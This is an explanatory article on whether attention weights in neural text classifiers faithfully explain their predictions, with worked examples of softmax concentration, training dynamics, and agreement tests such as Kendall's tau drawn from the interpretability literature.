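# Do attention weights explain a text classifier's predictions? Concentration on a few words and the tests of what it means

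## What attention weights are and what it would mean for them to explain a prediction

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Neural classifiers turn words into vectors (lists of numbers) and process them using many learned parameters, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision by reading those parameters. Many of these classifiers contain an *attention layer*, which gives every position in the text a non-negative number called an attention weight. The weights for one text add up to 1. Developers often print the text with each word shaded according to its weight. This heat map seems to show the reason for the prediction, especially when one or two words have nearly all the weight.

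In 2019, researchers began to dispute openly whether attention weights give a reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that standard attention layers do not provide meaningful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on how one defines explanation.

### From four words to a prediction

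Most of the dispute concerns one simple design, which Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, draw under the caption "a typical model in the debate". It has a single attention layer, unlike the transformers behind current language models, which have many. Take the review "the film was dull" and a classifier that outputs the probability that a review is positive. (All figures for this sentence are illustrative.)

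The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Jain and Wallace used vectors of 300 numbers. The vectors go into the *encoder*, here a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). A BiLSTM has two networks that each keep a running summary of the text, one reading from the first token to the last and the other from the last to the first. At each position $t$, the encoder joins the two summaries into one vector, the *hidden state* $h_t$.

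The attention layer then computes a score $e_t$ for each hidden state. Two formulas are common. The additive score is

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$$

and the scaled dot-product score is

$$e_t = \frac{h_t \cdot Q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters, $m$ is the length of the hidden state, and $\tanh$ maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The vector $Q$ is the *query*, which in question answering encodes the question. A classifier that reads a single text has no question, so $Q$ is either a learned parameter or is omitted from the formula, as Bastings and Filippova note.

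A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Suppose the four scores are 0, 0.92, 0.41 and 3.81. Their exponentials are about 1, 2.5, 1.5 and 45, which add up to 50. Dividing by 50 gives the attention distribution:

| the | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

On a heat map, "dull" would be dark and the other three words nearly white.

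The classifier multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results to get one vector for the whole text, $h_a = \sum_t a_t h_t$. The output layer takes the dot product of this vector with a learned vector $\theta$ and converts it to a probability, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_a)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Because the sum is linear, the output can be written as $\sigma(\sum_t a_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t))$. Each position contributes its weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$, the push that its hidden state would give on its own. If the pushes are −0.5, −1, −1 and −2.34, the contributions are −0.01, −0.05, −0.03 and −2.11. They add up to −2.20, which gives a 0.10 probability of "positive". In this example, "dull" supplies almost all of what reaches the output layer. But the heat map shows only the weights. A position with a weight of 0.90 and a push near zero would look just as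 dark and contribute almost nothing.

A second difference between the map and the computation is that the weights multiply hidden states, not words. The map shows 0.90 over "dull", but that weight applies to the hidden state at the fourth position, which the encoder computes from "the film was" as well as "dull". How much of that state concerns "dull" depends on the encoder.

### How the weights came to serve as explanations

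Attention of this kind comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a model that computes a new set of weights over the source sentence for each word of the translation, so that it would not have to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. They plotted the weights as a grid of French words against English words and offered the plot as "an intuitive way to inspect" which words correspond. In one example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the strong weights run in reverse order across the phrase because French reverses the word order.

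A bilingual reader can check such a grid because there is a fact about which English word "zone" translates. There is no such fact for a review labelled "negative", since the label belongs to the whole text. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) recognized this difference in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", such as translation or summarization. Jain and Wallace quote the first half of that sentence as the common view in the field and leave off the qualification. The quotation is unfair to Li and colleagues, but it describes the field more accurately, since other researchers had by then started using attention to explain classification too.

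*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) used attention to classify reviews and assign topic labels. The network attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the paper describes its learned query as representing a fixed question, "what is the informative word". The paper says that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". It supports this with heat maps in which words such as "delicious" and "terrible" stand out, and with a count over a whole test set, in which "good" gets higher weights in reviews with higher ratings and "bad" gets higher weights in reviews with lower ones. The count is better evidence than the heat maps because it shows that the weights respond to context, but it doesn't show whether the output would have differed without them.

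Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained a network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries, with a separate attention distribution for each of nearly 9,000 codes. They concluded that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". Unlike most of their predecessors, they had a person judge the explanations. For each of 100 predicted codes, a physician read the four-word snippet that each of four methods ranked highest, with five words of context on either side, and marked the snippets that adequately explained the code.

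| Method of choosing the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on words | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The method in the second row compares words in the note with words in the code's description and never uses the classifier, yet it did about as well as attention. (Mullenbach and colleagues point out that it had some help, because they left out the cases where it found no match.) So a physician's approval shows that a snippet is a good reason for the code, which may be enough for someone checking a bill, but it cannot show that the classifier relied on the snippet.

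Doubts about the practice are older than the 2019 dispute. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built an attention model that predicts heart failure from patients' past visits and presented it as clinically interpretable. But they warned that in the standard design, recurrence in the hidden states "hinders interpretation of the model". They therefore used recurrent networks only to compute the weights. Each vector that the weights multiply is a linear function of a single visit, so the final score splits exactly into contributions from each recorded diagnosis or drug. The score of the BiLSTM classifier above does not split this way.

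### Faithful and plausible explanations

In the literature, an explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the model's output. The physician's ratings measure plausibility, but faithfulness depends on the classifier's inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a reason that played no part in the prediction.

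Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

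The attention map of "the film was dull" is as plausible as a map can be, because anyone asked to pick the decisive word would pick "dull". But this plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness, since a reader would have accepted the same map from a classifier that worked in a completely different way.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ask for both properties. In their reading, an author who presents a heat map is ranking the positions, so a position with a higher weight should matter more to the output than one with a lower weight. A faithful ranking counts as a success even when the prediction is wrong, because a developer looking for the cause of an error needs to know what the model actually used.

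Faithfulness can also be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some input because explanations simplify, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of text. There is still no direct way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says that researchers assess it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

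### Two requirements and how to measure them

Jain and Wallace proposed two such proxies. If attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they reasoned, then

1. the weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is, and
2. different weights should produce a different prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call these requirements *consistency* and *exclusivity*. Jain and Wallace reported that BiLSTM classifiers met neither reliably. Their tests use two measures of importance, a way to compare rankings, and two measures of distance, all of which recur throughout the later literature.

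**Gradient importance** is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in one input word. If scaling up the input for "dull" by 0.01 lowers the output from 0.100 to 0.097, the slope is −0.003/0.01 = −0.3, and the importance is its absolute value, 0.3. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed during this calculation, so it measures the word's effect at the weight shown on the heat map.

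**Leave-one-out importance** is how much the output changes when one word is removed. The whole classifier runs again on the shorter text, so the attention layer computes new weights. If the classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.10 for the full sentence and 0.55 for "the film was", the importance of "dull" is 0.45.

**Kendall's tau** measures how closely two rankings agree. It takes the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relation and −1 a complete reversal. The attention weights rank the example as dull, film, was, the. Suppose the gradient importances are 0.30 for "dull", 0.06 for "was", 0.04 for "film" and 0.01 for "the". Of the six pairs, only "film" and "was" change places, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This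 is a harsh score, because the rankings agree on the word that holds 90 percent of the attention and differ only in the order of two words that barely matter.

**Total variation distance (TVD)** measures how far a prediction has moved. It is half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

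Jain and Wallace also use total variation distance to measure leave-one-out importance. With two classes, it equals the change in either probability. For example, if a prediction moves from 0.10 positive and 0.90 negative to 0.55 positive and 0.45 negative, the distance is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD)** measures how different two attention distributions are. With $\bar{a}$ for the average of the two, and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}[p \parallel q] = \sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$, it is

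$$\text{JSD}(a_1, a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[a_1 \parallel \bar{a}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[a_2 \parallel \bar{a}]$$

The JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for distributions that share no position. If we swap the weights of "film" and "dull", so that "film" gets 0.90, the average weight at both positions is 0.475. Each KL term is then 0.05 ln(0.05/0.475) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.475) = 0.46, and the JSD, which is the average of the two terms, is also 0.46.

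The same swap illustrates the second requirement. With the pushes given earlier, the output rises from 0.10 to 0.26, a TVD of 0.16, so the weights made a difference. Suppose instead that the encoder had spread the negative information across the words' states, so that the state at "film" also had a push of −2.34. The swap would then not change the output, and a heat map with "film" in black would fit the prediction as well as the original.

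Both requirements are disputed. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strong the agreement should be is subjective. Bastings and Filippova add that a gradient measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as how much a word contributed. They also ask why anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by them would not just use the gradients. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the first requirement as a test but object to the second. A two-class classifier reduces all its hidden states to a single number, and many different weightings can produce the same number. In their view, attention offers one explanation, and the existence of another does not make it false.

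### The texts

These experiments repeatedly use six collections of English text, each with two classes. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains single sentences, IMDb contains whole film reviews, AG News contains news articles, and 20 Newsgroups contains posts to online discussion groups. Diabetes and Anemia both come from MIMIC-III, the database of intensive-care records that Mullenbach and colleagues also used. The figures below come from Jain and Wallace. The F1 scores are for a BiLSTM with attention. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

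| Dataset | Classes | Average length (tokens) | Training texts per class | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | negative / positive | 19 | 3,034 / 3,321 | 0.81 |
| AG News | world / business | 36 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 0.96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball / hockey | 115 | 716 / 710 | 0.94 |
| IMDb | negative / positive | 179 | 12,500 / 12,500 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | no diabetes code / diabetes code | 1,858 | 6,381 / 1,353 | 0.79 |
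| Anemia | acute / chronic | 2,188 | 1,847 / 3,251 | 0.92 |

Serrano and Smith used larger collections with five or ten classes. One is also called IMDB, but it is a different set of reviews, with ten rating levels and an average of 395 words per review.

Whether an attention weight is high depends on the length of the text. If attention were spread evenly, each token would get about 0.05 in an average SST sentence and about 0.0005 in an average Anemia record. A weight of 0.05 is therefore ordinary in the SST sentence but a hundred times the even share in the Anemia record.

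## Why attention weights concentrate on a few words

Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. Dividing one weight by another gives

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = \exp(e_i - e_j)$$

so a word whose score leads another's by $g$ gets $e^g$ times as much weight. A lead of 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7, a lead of 3 by 20 and a lead of 5 by 148. In "the film was dull", the score for "dull" is 2.89 higher than the score for "film", which makes its weight 18 times as large.

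In a longer text, attention is divided among more tokens, so a token's score must be further above the others' scores to get the same weight. If one token's score before the softmax is $g$ higher than the equal scores of the other $n-1$ tokens, its weight is $e^g/(e^g + n - 1)$. This weight is 50 percent when $g = \ln(n-1)$ and 90 percent when $g = \ln(9(n-1))$.

| Average text | Tokens | Lead for half | Lead for 90 percent |
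|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentence | 19 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| IMDb review | 179 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Anemia record | 2,188 | 7.7 | 9.9 |

The Anemia record is 115 times as long as the SST sentence, but the score lead a word needs to get half the attention is less than three times as large. Raising the word's share from half to 90 percent requires increasing that lead by about 2.2, regardless of the text's length, because $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, although alternatives such as sparsemax can.

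### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest weight. It ignores how the rest of the attention is spread, so researchers also use entropy, $H = -\sum_t a_t \ln a_t$. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. Entropy in nats is hard to picture, but $e^H$ converts it into an effective number of words, meaning the number of equally weighted words that would have the same entropy. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) track concentration during training with a second effective number, $1/\sum_t a_t^2$.

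| Attention distribution | Largest weight | Entropy | $e^H$ | $1/\sum a_t^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the film was dull" | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Four equal weights | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 |
| 179 tokens, one with half the weight, the rest equal | 0.50 | 3.28 | 27 | 4.0 |

The two effective numbers are close for the four-word sentence but very different for the long review. The review's 178 tiny weights together hold half the attention, so they affect the entropy, but they almost vanish when squared. Whether attention in a long text counts as "concentrated" can therefore depend on the measure.

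### How training produces a lead

Training only reduces a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and this loss has no term for how concentrated the attention weights are. Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it.

Write $s_t$ for the push of position $t$ and $s = \sum_t a_t s_t$ for the weighted total. Let $y$ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct label. If the scores were free to move on their own, one step would change the score at position $t$ in proportion to

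$$(1-p)\; a_t\; y\,(s_t - s)$$

A position's score rises if it pushes towards the correct label harder than the weighted average, and falls if it pushes less hard. Suppose "the film was dull" has the label "negative", the pushes are −0.5, −1, −1 and −2.34 as before, and the four weights start out equal. Then $s$ is −1.21 and the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.77. The formula gives +0.065 for "dull", −0.041 for "the" and −0.012 for each of the other two words. At the next step, the lead of "dull" and its weight both grow.

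This account assumes that the classifier already associates "dull" with the negative label. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue that the model, roughly speaking, first learns which words occur with which label, while the attention weights are still nearly equal, and then learns to attend to those words because doing so lowers the loss.

To test this, they trained some classifiers normally and others with the attention weights frozen at equal values. For each position in a text, they computed the probability that the frozen classifier would give the correct label if all the attention went to that position. They then checked whether the normal classifier's most attended position was among the top 5 percent by this probability. It was 53 percent of the time on IMDb, 65 percent on 20 Newsgroups, 39 percent on AG News and 20 percent on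 SST, compared with 5 to 8 percent by chance. The frozen classifiers' attention weights were never trained, so what these classifiers learned about individual words cannot have come from attention. On IMDb, however, the most attended position was outside the top 5 percent in almost half the cases.

Snell and colleagues also tried to block the first stage. They trained a network to copy its input, using inputs that were all reorderings of the same 40 words. Since every word occurs with every output, the network can't learn anything from counting which words occur together. It sometimes failed to learn this seemingly trivial task. When each input used 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60, it succeeded in every run. This experiment is better evidence for the order of the stages than the agreement figures because it changes the supposed cause, although it tested copying, not classification.

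### Why a small lead grows

The formula above contains the weight $a_t$, so a word that already has more attention gets larger updates. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2021), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, worked out the consequences for an artificial task. Each sentence has one topic word, which determines the label, and $m$ other words drawn at random from a much larger vocabulary. Each word has an embedding (the vector that the weights multiply) and a separate key, and its score is the dot product of its key with the query. They assume that all scores and embeddings start near zero, that the query is fixed, and that the non-topic words' scores and embeddings barely change.

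Under these assumptions, the length of a topic word's embedding and its score $e$ rise together throughout training:

$$\lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{2\left(e + \frac{\exp(e) - 1}{m}\right)}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding multiplied by the length of the query. With 20 other words in the sentence, a length of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 3 and about half the attention, and a length of 5.0 to a score of 5 and 88 percent. A larger weight makes the embedding grow faster, and a longer embedding makes the score grow faster. The relation holds for any classifier on top of the attention layer. For a fixed linear classifier whose weight vectors are linearly independent, Lu and colleagues also prove that training ends with the model attending to the topic word in every sentence and the loss approaching zero.

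Lu and colleagues checked the formula on artificial sentences with four topics and 20 non-topic words each. The measured curves matched it for three classifiers: a fixed linear one, a trainable linear one and a trainable two-layer one. All three classified every test sentence correctly, but the simpler classifiers produced larger topic-word scores. They explain that a more flexible classifier can reduce more of the loss by itself, which leaves a weaker training signal for the attention layer. The sharpness of a heat map thus depends partly on the classifier, which does not itself select words.

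Real sentences have no single topic word. On a two-class version of SST, most of the 50 highest-scoring words still stayed close to the predicted curve, but some deviated from it in pairs, such as "best" and "powerful". "Best" occurred in 128 training examples, 103 of them positive, and "powerful" occurred in only 36, all positive. The score of "best" rose first and fell late in training, while the score of "powerful" started to rise only later.

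The early lead of "best" fits the theory of Snell and colleagues. In their simplified model with two labels, a word's association with a label initially grows at a rate equal to the difference between the word's counts under the two labels, with each occurrence divided by the length of the text. Without the division by length, that difference is 78 for "best" and 36 for "powerful". A word's frequency matters most at first, and how reliably it indicates a label matters more later. A classifier whose training stops early may therefore put its highest attention weights on common words that are only fairly good evidence.

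### When the peak falls on words that indicate the label

Growing leads do not guarantee that the most informative words get the highest attention scores. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) examines when those words do. It distinguishes a token's *attention score*, $e_t$, from its *polarity score*, the push $s_t$. The main analysis covers a classifier without an encoder, so each word has the same two scores in every text. It also assumes balanced, symmetric data in which each token is positive (occurring only in positive texts), negative (only in negative texts) or neutral (evenly in both).

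Their attention score is $h_t \cdot Q/\lambda$, where the scaling factor $\lambda$ replaces the usual $\sqrt{m}$. Two effects compete during training. The first raises the scores of both positive and negative words, because they push the prediction harder than the average of their text does. The second depends on $Q \cdot \theta$, the overlap between the query and the output vector. If the overlap is positive, positive words gain attention and negative words lose it, and if it is negative, the reverse happens. This second effect becomes relatively stronger as $\lambda$ grows. With a moderate $\lambda$, positive and negative words should both score higher than neutral words. If $\lambda$ is very large, one of the two groups can fall below the neutral words. If $\lambda$ is very small, the analysis of the polarity scores no longer holds.

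The experiments agreed. With $\lambda = 10$, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones on SST, IMDb and 20 Newsgroups. With $\lambda = 100$ on SST, positive words scored below neutral ones, but the classifier was about as accurate (81.2 percent, against 82.2) because the polarity scores were still large and had the right signs. Adding a penalty that kept $Q \cdot \theta$ small restored the expected order of attention scores without significantly improving accuracy. Accuracy is therefore not evidence that the heat map highlights the right words.

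Sun and Lu also report test accuracy for several kinds of encoder. These are the percentages for IMDb:

| $\lambda$ | No encoder | Affine layer (each word separately) | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.5 | 73.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.4 |

At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the weights are almost equal, so the classifier just averages its vectors, and its performance barely drops. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the scores are a thousand times larger than the raw dot products. Tiny initial differences can then put nearly all the weight on an arbitrary word before the classifier has learned which words matter. That probably explains why the classifier without an encoder does little better than guessing. The LSTM's performance hardly drops, probably because its hidden states carry information from other words, so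 even a badly chosen position contains enough to classify the review.

A word can also receive a large weight because the other words in the text have even lower scores. Sun and Lu found that a few neutral words in SST had unusually high average weights and traced this to the three-word text "is this progress". All three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the least negative. A heat map does not show whether a word's score was high or only higher than the others, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

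### When concentration helps

Averaging works on film reviews, presumably because most reviews contain several words of opinion, but it works badly when the evidence is in a few tokens of a long text. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, model this case with random vectors. Negative examples are pure noise, while positive examples contain the same weak signal in a few tokens, whose positions vary between examples.

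For a text of length $L$, a linear classifier on the averaged tokens needs a signal strength that grows faster than $\sqrt{L}$ to classify perfectly in the limit of long texts. An attention classifier with the best possible parameters needs only slightly more than $\sqrt{2 \ln L}$. At 2,188 tokens, the length of an average Anemia record, these expressions equal 47 and 3.9. The results are for infinitely long texts, so these values only roughly indicate how much averaging can weaken the signal.

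Barnfield and colleagues also study whether training produces such parameters. They prove that two gradient steps are enough to align the query partly with the signal, in a separate limit where the length is fixed and the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension of the vectors. Simulations with ten tokens and 1,000 dimensions matched the predicted alignment. But for some learning rates, signal strengths and proportions of positive examples, the query points away from the signal, so the attention layer gives less weight to the tokens that contain it.

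### How far concentration goes

Tarzanagh and colleagues study what happens to the weights if training continues forever. They fix the output vector and train only the query, using a loss that always falls as the output moves towards the correct label. In their main result for gradient descent, the query's length grows without limit while its direction settles. Lengthening the query multiplies every gap between two tokens' scores by the same factor, so in the limit one token in each text receives all the weight.

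The direction solves a *max-margin* problem, which is to find the shortest query that scores the chosen token in every training text at least 1 higher than every other token. A query 7.4 times as long in the same direction would give the chosen token at least 90 percent of the attention in a 179-token review.

Which token gradient descent selects depends on where training starts. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it reaches the direction that selects the best token (the one that pushes hardest towards the correct label) only for a single training text whose other tokens all push equally hard. With more texts and arbitrary pushes, they prove convergence only if the query starts out long enough and close enough to a suitable direction. The tokens selected in that case are *locally optimal*, meaning that each pushes harder than the tokens whose scores it exceeds by exactly 1 in the max-margin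 solution. A token with an even lower score may push harder than the selected one. So even in this idealized setting, attention may concentrate on a token that is not the strongest evidence in the text. For joint training of the query and the output vector, they analyse the best solutions under a growing limit on parameter size, but do not establish the path that gradient descent takes.

Their main test on real data used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small pictures. As the theory predicts, the effective number of attended patches fell over 400 epochs (passes through the training data) as the attention parameters grew. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) examines the same tendency in softmax models more generally and cites evidence that softmax attention has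 much lower entropy than linear alternatives.

In practice, training stops well before the limit, and the updates that concentrate attention shrink along the way. In the four-word example, the update to the score of "dull" is 0.065 when the weights are equal but only 0.013 once "dull" has 90 percent of the attention. The update shrinks because the classifier is by then nearly certain of the label and because "dull" makes up most of the average it is compared with.

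Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, measured this fading by comparing ordinary (*soft*) attention with *hard* attention, which classifies from a single selected segment. Each input was a mosaic of five CIFAR-10 images, only one of which determined the label. They fixed the weight on that image at various levels and trained the rest of the model. With soft attention, the loss could fall almost to zero even when the other four images kept a fair share of the weight, so a sharper peak could reduce it little further. With hard attention, the loss stayed above zero until the relevant image had all the weight, and the gain from sharpening was small at first but grew as that weight increased.

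They then trained all the parts together and counted the inputs for which the model gave high values to both the correct label and the relevant segment. Soft attention classified 75.3 percent of the mosaics correctly but met this stricter standard on only 37.1 percent. A third method, which averages the predictions for separate segments instead of averaging the segments, classified 77.9 percent correctly and met the standard on 62.0 percent. On HateXplain, a collection of posts in which people have marked the words that justify each label, soft attention with plain word embeddings classified 51.6 percent of posts correctly and met the standard on 4.6 percent, while the third method classified 54.6 percent correctly and met it on 22.6 percent. Ordinary training can leave attention too diffuse, or focused on the wrong words, with little loss of accuracy.

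The length of the training texts also affects how concentrated attention is. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same amount of computation for each. Models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy and more weights near zero. This was also true when the researchers tested all the models on texts of the same length, so the length of the test texts cannot explain the difference.

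Muhtar and colleagues attribute the effect to softmax and to position encodings that favour nearby tokens. Softmax could contribute because the same lead concentrates attention more when there are fewer tokens. To give one token half the attention among 8,192, a model has to learn a lead of 9.0, which would give a token 94 percent among 512. These models have many attention layers, though, and some of their concentration may fall on attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention despite having little content. More concentration did not always come with better text prediction, since the models trained on 2,048 and 4,096 tokens predicted text best and the one trained on 8,192 did clearly worse.

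### What a peak implies

A peak shows that the scoring function separated one hidden state from the others, but not how much the output depends on that separation. During training, a position's push affects its score only through the factor $s_t - s$ in the update formula. If every position in a text pushes equally hard, that factor is zero everywhere. The text then provides no training signal for creating or removing a peak, and the peak's position may come from the random starting values or from training on other texts.

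An encoder that spreads information across positions can bring a classifier close to this state. Snell and colleagues built a task in which a 40-word sequence is positive only if it contains a certain keyword, and trained an LSTM classifier on it with equal attention weights. Early in training, the hidden state at the keyword contributed most to a "positive" prediction. After long training, it contributed about as much as the average position, and the last position contributed most. If an attention layer were added at that point, weight on the last word would raise the "positive" score more than weight on the keyword. To measure how much a real classifier's output depends on where its attention peaks, researchers have to move the peak and run the output layer again.

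## Agreement between attention weights and other measures of word importance

In their first experiment, Jain and Wallace left each classifier's attention weights as they were and compared them with gradient and leave-one-out importance. For every text in the test set, they

1. ran the classifier and recorded its output and attention weights,
2. computed each word's gradient importance while holding the attention weights fixed,
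3. computed each word's leave-one-out importance, and
4. computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each set of importances.

Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed in step 2 because a word affects the output by two routes. A small change to "dull" changes the hidden states that the attention layer adds up, but it also changes the scores and therefore the weights. Fixing the weights blocks the second route, so each word keeps the attention shown on the heat map. When the classifier runs normally, its weights always depend on the words. But leave-one-out importance lets the weights change and gave comparable results, so holding them fixed probably matters little.

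The table gives the mean tau for each class, with classes in the same order as in the earlier table of datasets. The last column is for a simpler encoder that transforms each word's vector separately, without mixing in context from other positions.

| Dataset | BiLSTM attention and gradients | BiLSTM attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder's attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
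| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

If there are no ties, two rankings with a given tau agree on the order of a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all word pairs. Attention and gradients agree on about 69 percent of pairs for IMDb and 54 percent for the baseball posts in 20 Newsgroups, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation is statistically significant in almost every IMDb review but in fewer than 60 percent of SST sentences. Jain and Wallace attribute this mainly to length, since a weak correlation is easier to detect in a long text.

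They expected the simple encoder to do better and suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden states are the problem, because every word in the text can influence them. But some of the simple encoder's agreement follows from arithmetic. Write $s_t$ for the push of word $t$ and $s$ for the weighted total, as before. With the weights fixed, a small change in $s_t$ changes the total by $a_t$ times as much, so gradient importance is proportional to the attention weight. Deleting word $t$ makes all the other weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-a_t)$, which changes the total by

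$$\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,\lvert s_t - s\rvert$$

Both measures of importance contain the attention weight as a factor, because attention is part of what makes a word important in this classifier. The high tau therefore shows that attention heat maps can work with such an encoder, but it isn't independent evidence that the attention layer gives high weights to good words.

### Irrelevant words and the top of the ranking

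Tau counts every pair of words equally, and most pairs in a long text consist of two words that hardly matter. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and therefore 15,931 pairs. If attention and gradients agreed perfectly on the five most important words and ordered the other 174 at random, the expected tau would be only about 0.06, because just 880 of the 15,931 pairs include any of the five. For an average Anemia record, the expected tau would be 0.005.

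Jain and Wallace acknowledge this shortcoming but doubt that noise explains their results, because noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet on average, the agreement between these two measures is more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores, and about 0.25 higher than the agreement between attention and gradients. The only exception is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Jain and Wallace also note that agreement with leave-one-out scores is about 0.375 higher on average for the simple encoder's attention than for the BiLSTM's, although the texts contain just as many irrelevant words.

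These replies are good evidence that BiLSTM attention orders words differently from the other measures, but they don't show where in the ranking they differ. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a change in a word, so they may order even the unimportant words alike. With the simple encoder, the attention weight is a factor in both measures for every word. So BiLSTM attention could match the other measures on the top few words and still get a lower tau. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement may be strong for the top $k$ words only. They did not test this, and they note that it would be hard to choose $k$ and to correlate two lists that contain different words.

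The concession matters most when attention is concentrated. If one word in a 179-token review has 90 percent of the attention, the other 178 weights average 0.0006, and a heat map leaves those words nearly white. Yet tau depends almost entirely on how those words are ordered, because the highlighted word is in only 178 of the 15,931 pairs. If gradients ranked that word last but agreed with attention about every other pair, tau would be 0.98, even though the heat map would be wrong about the only word it highlights. So when attention is concentrated, we can't tell from a low or high tau whether the map is right. In one negative film review that Jain and Wallace print, attention peaks at "waste" and tau is 0.29, which leaves open whether gradients also rank "waste" first.

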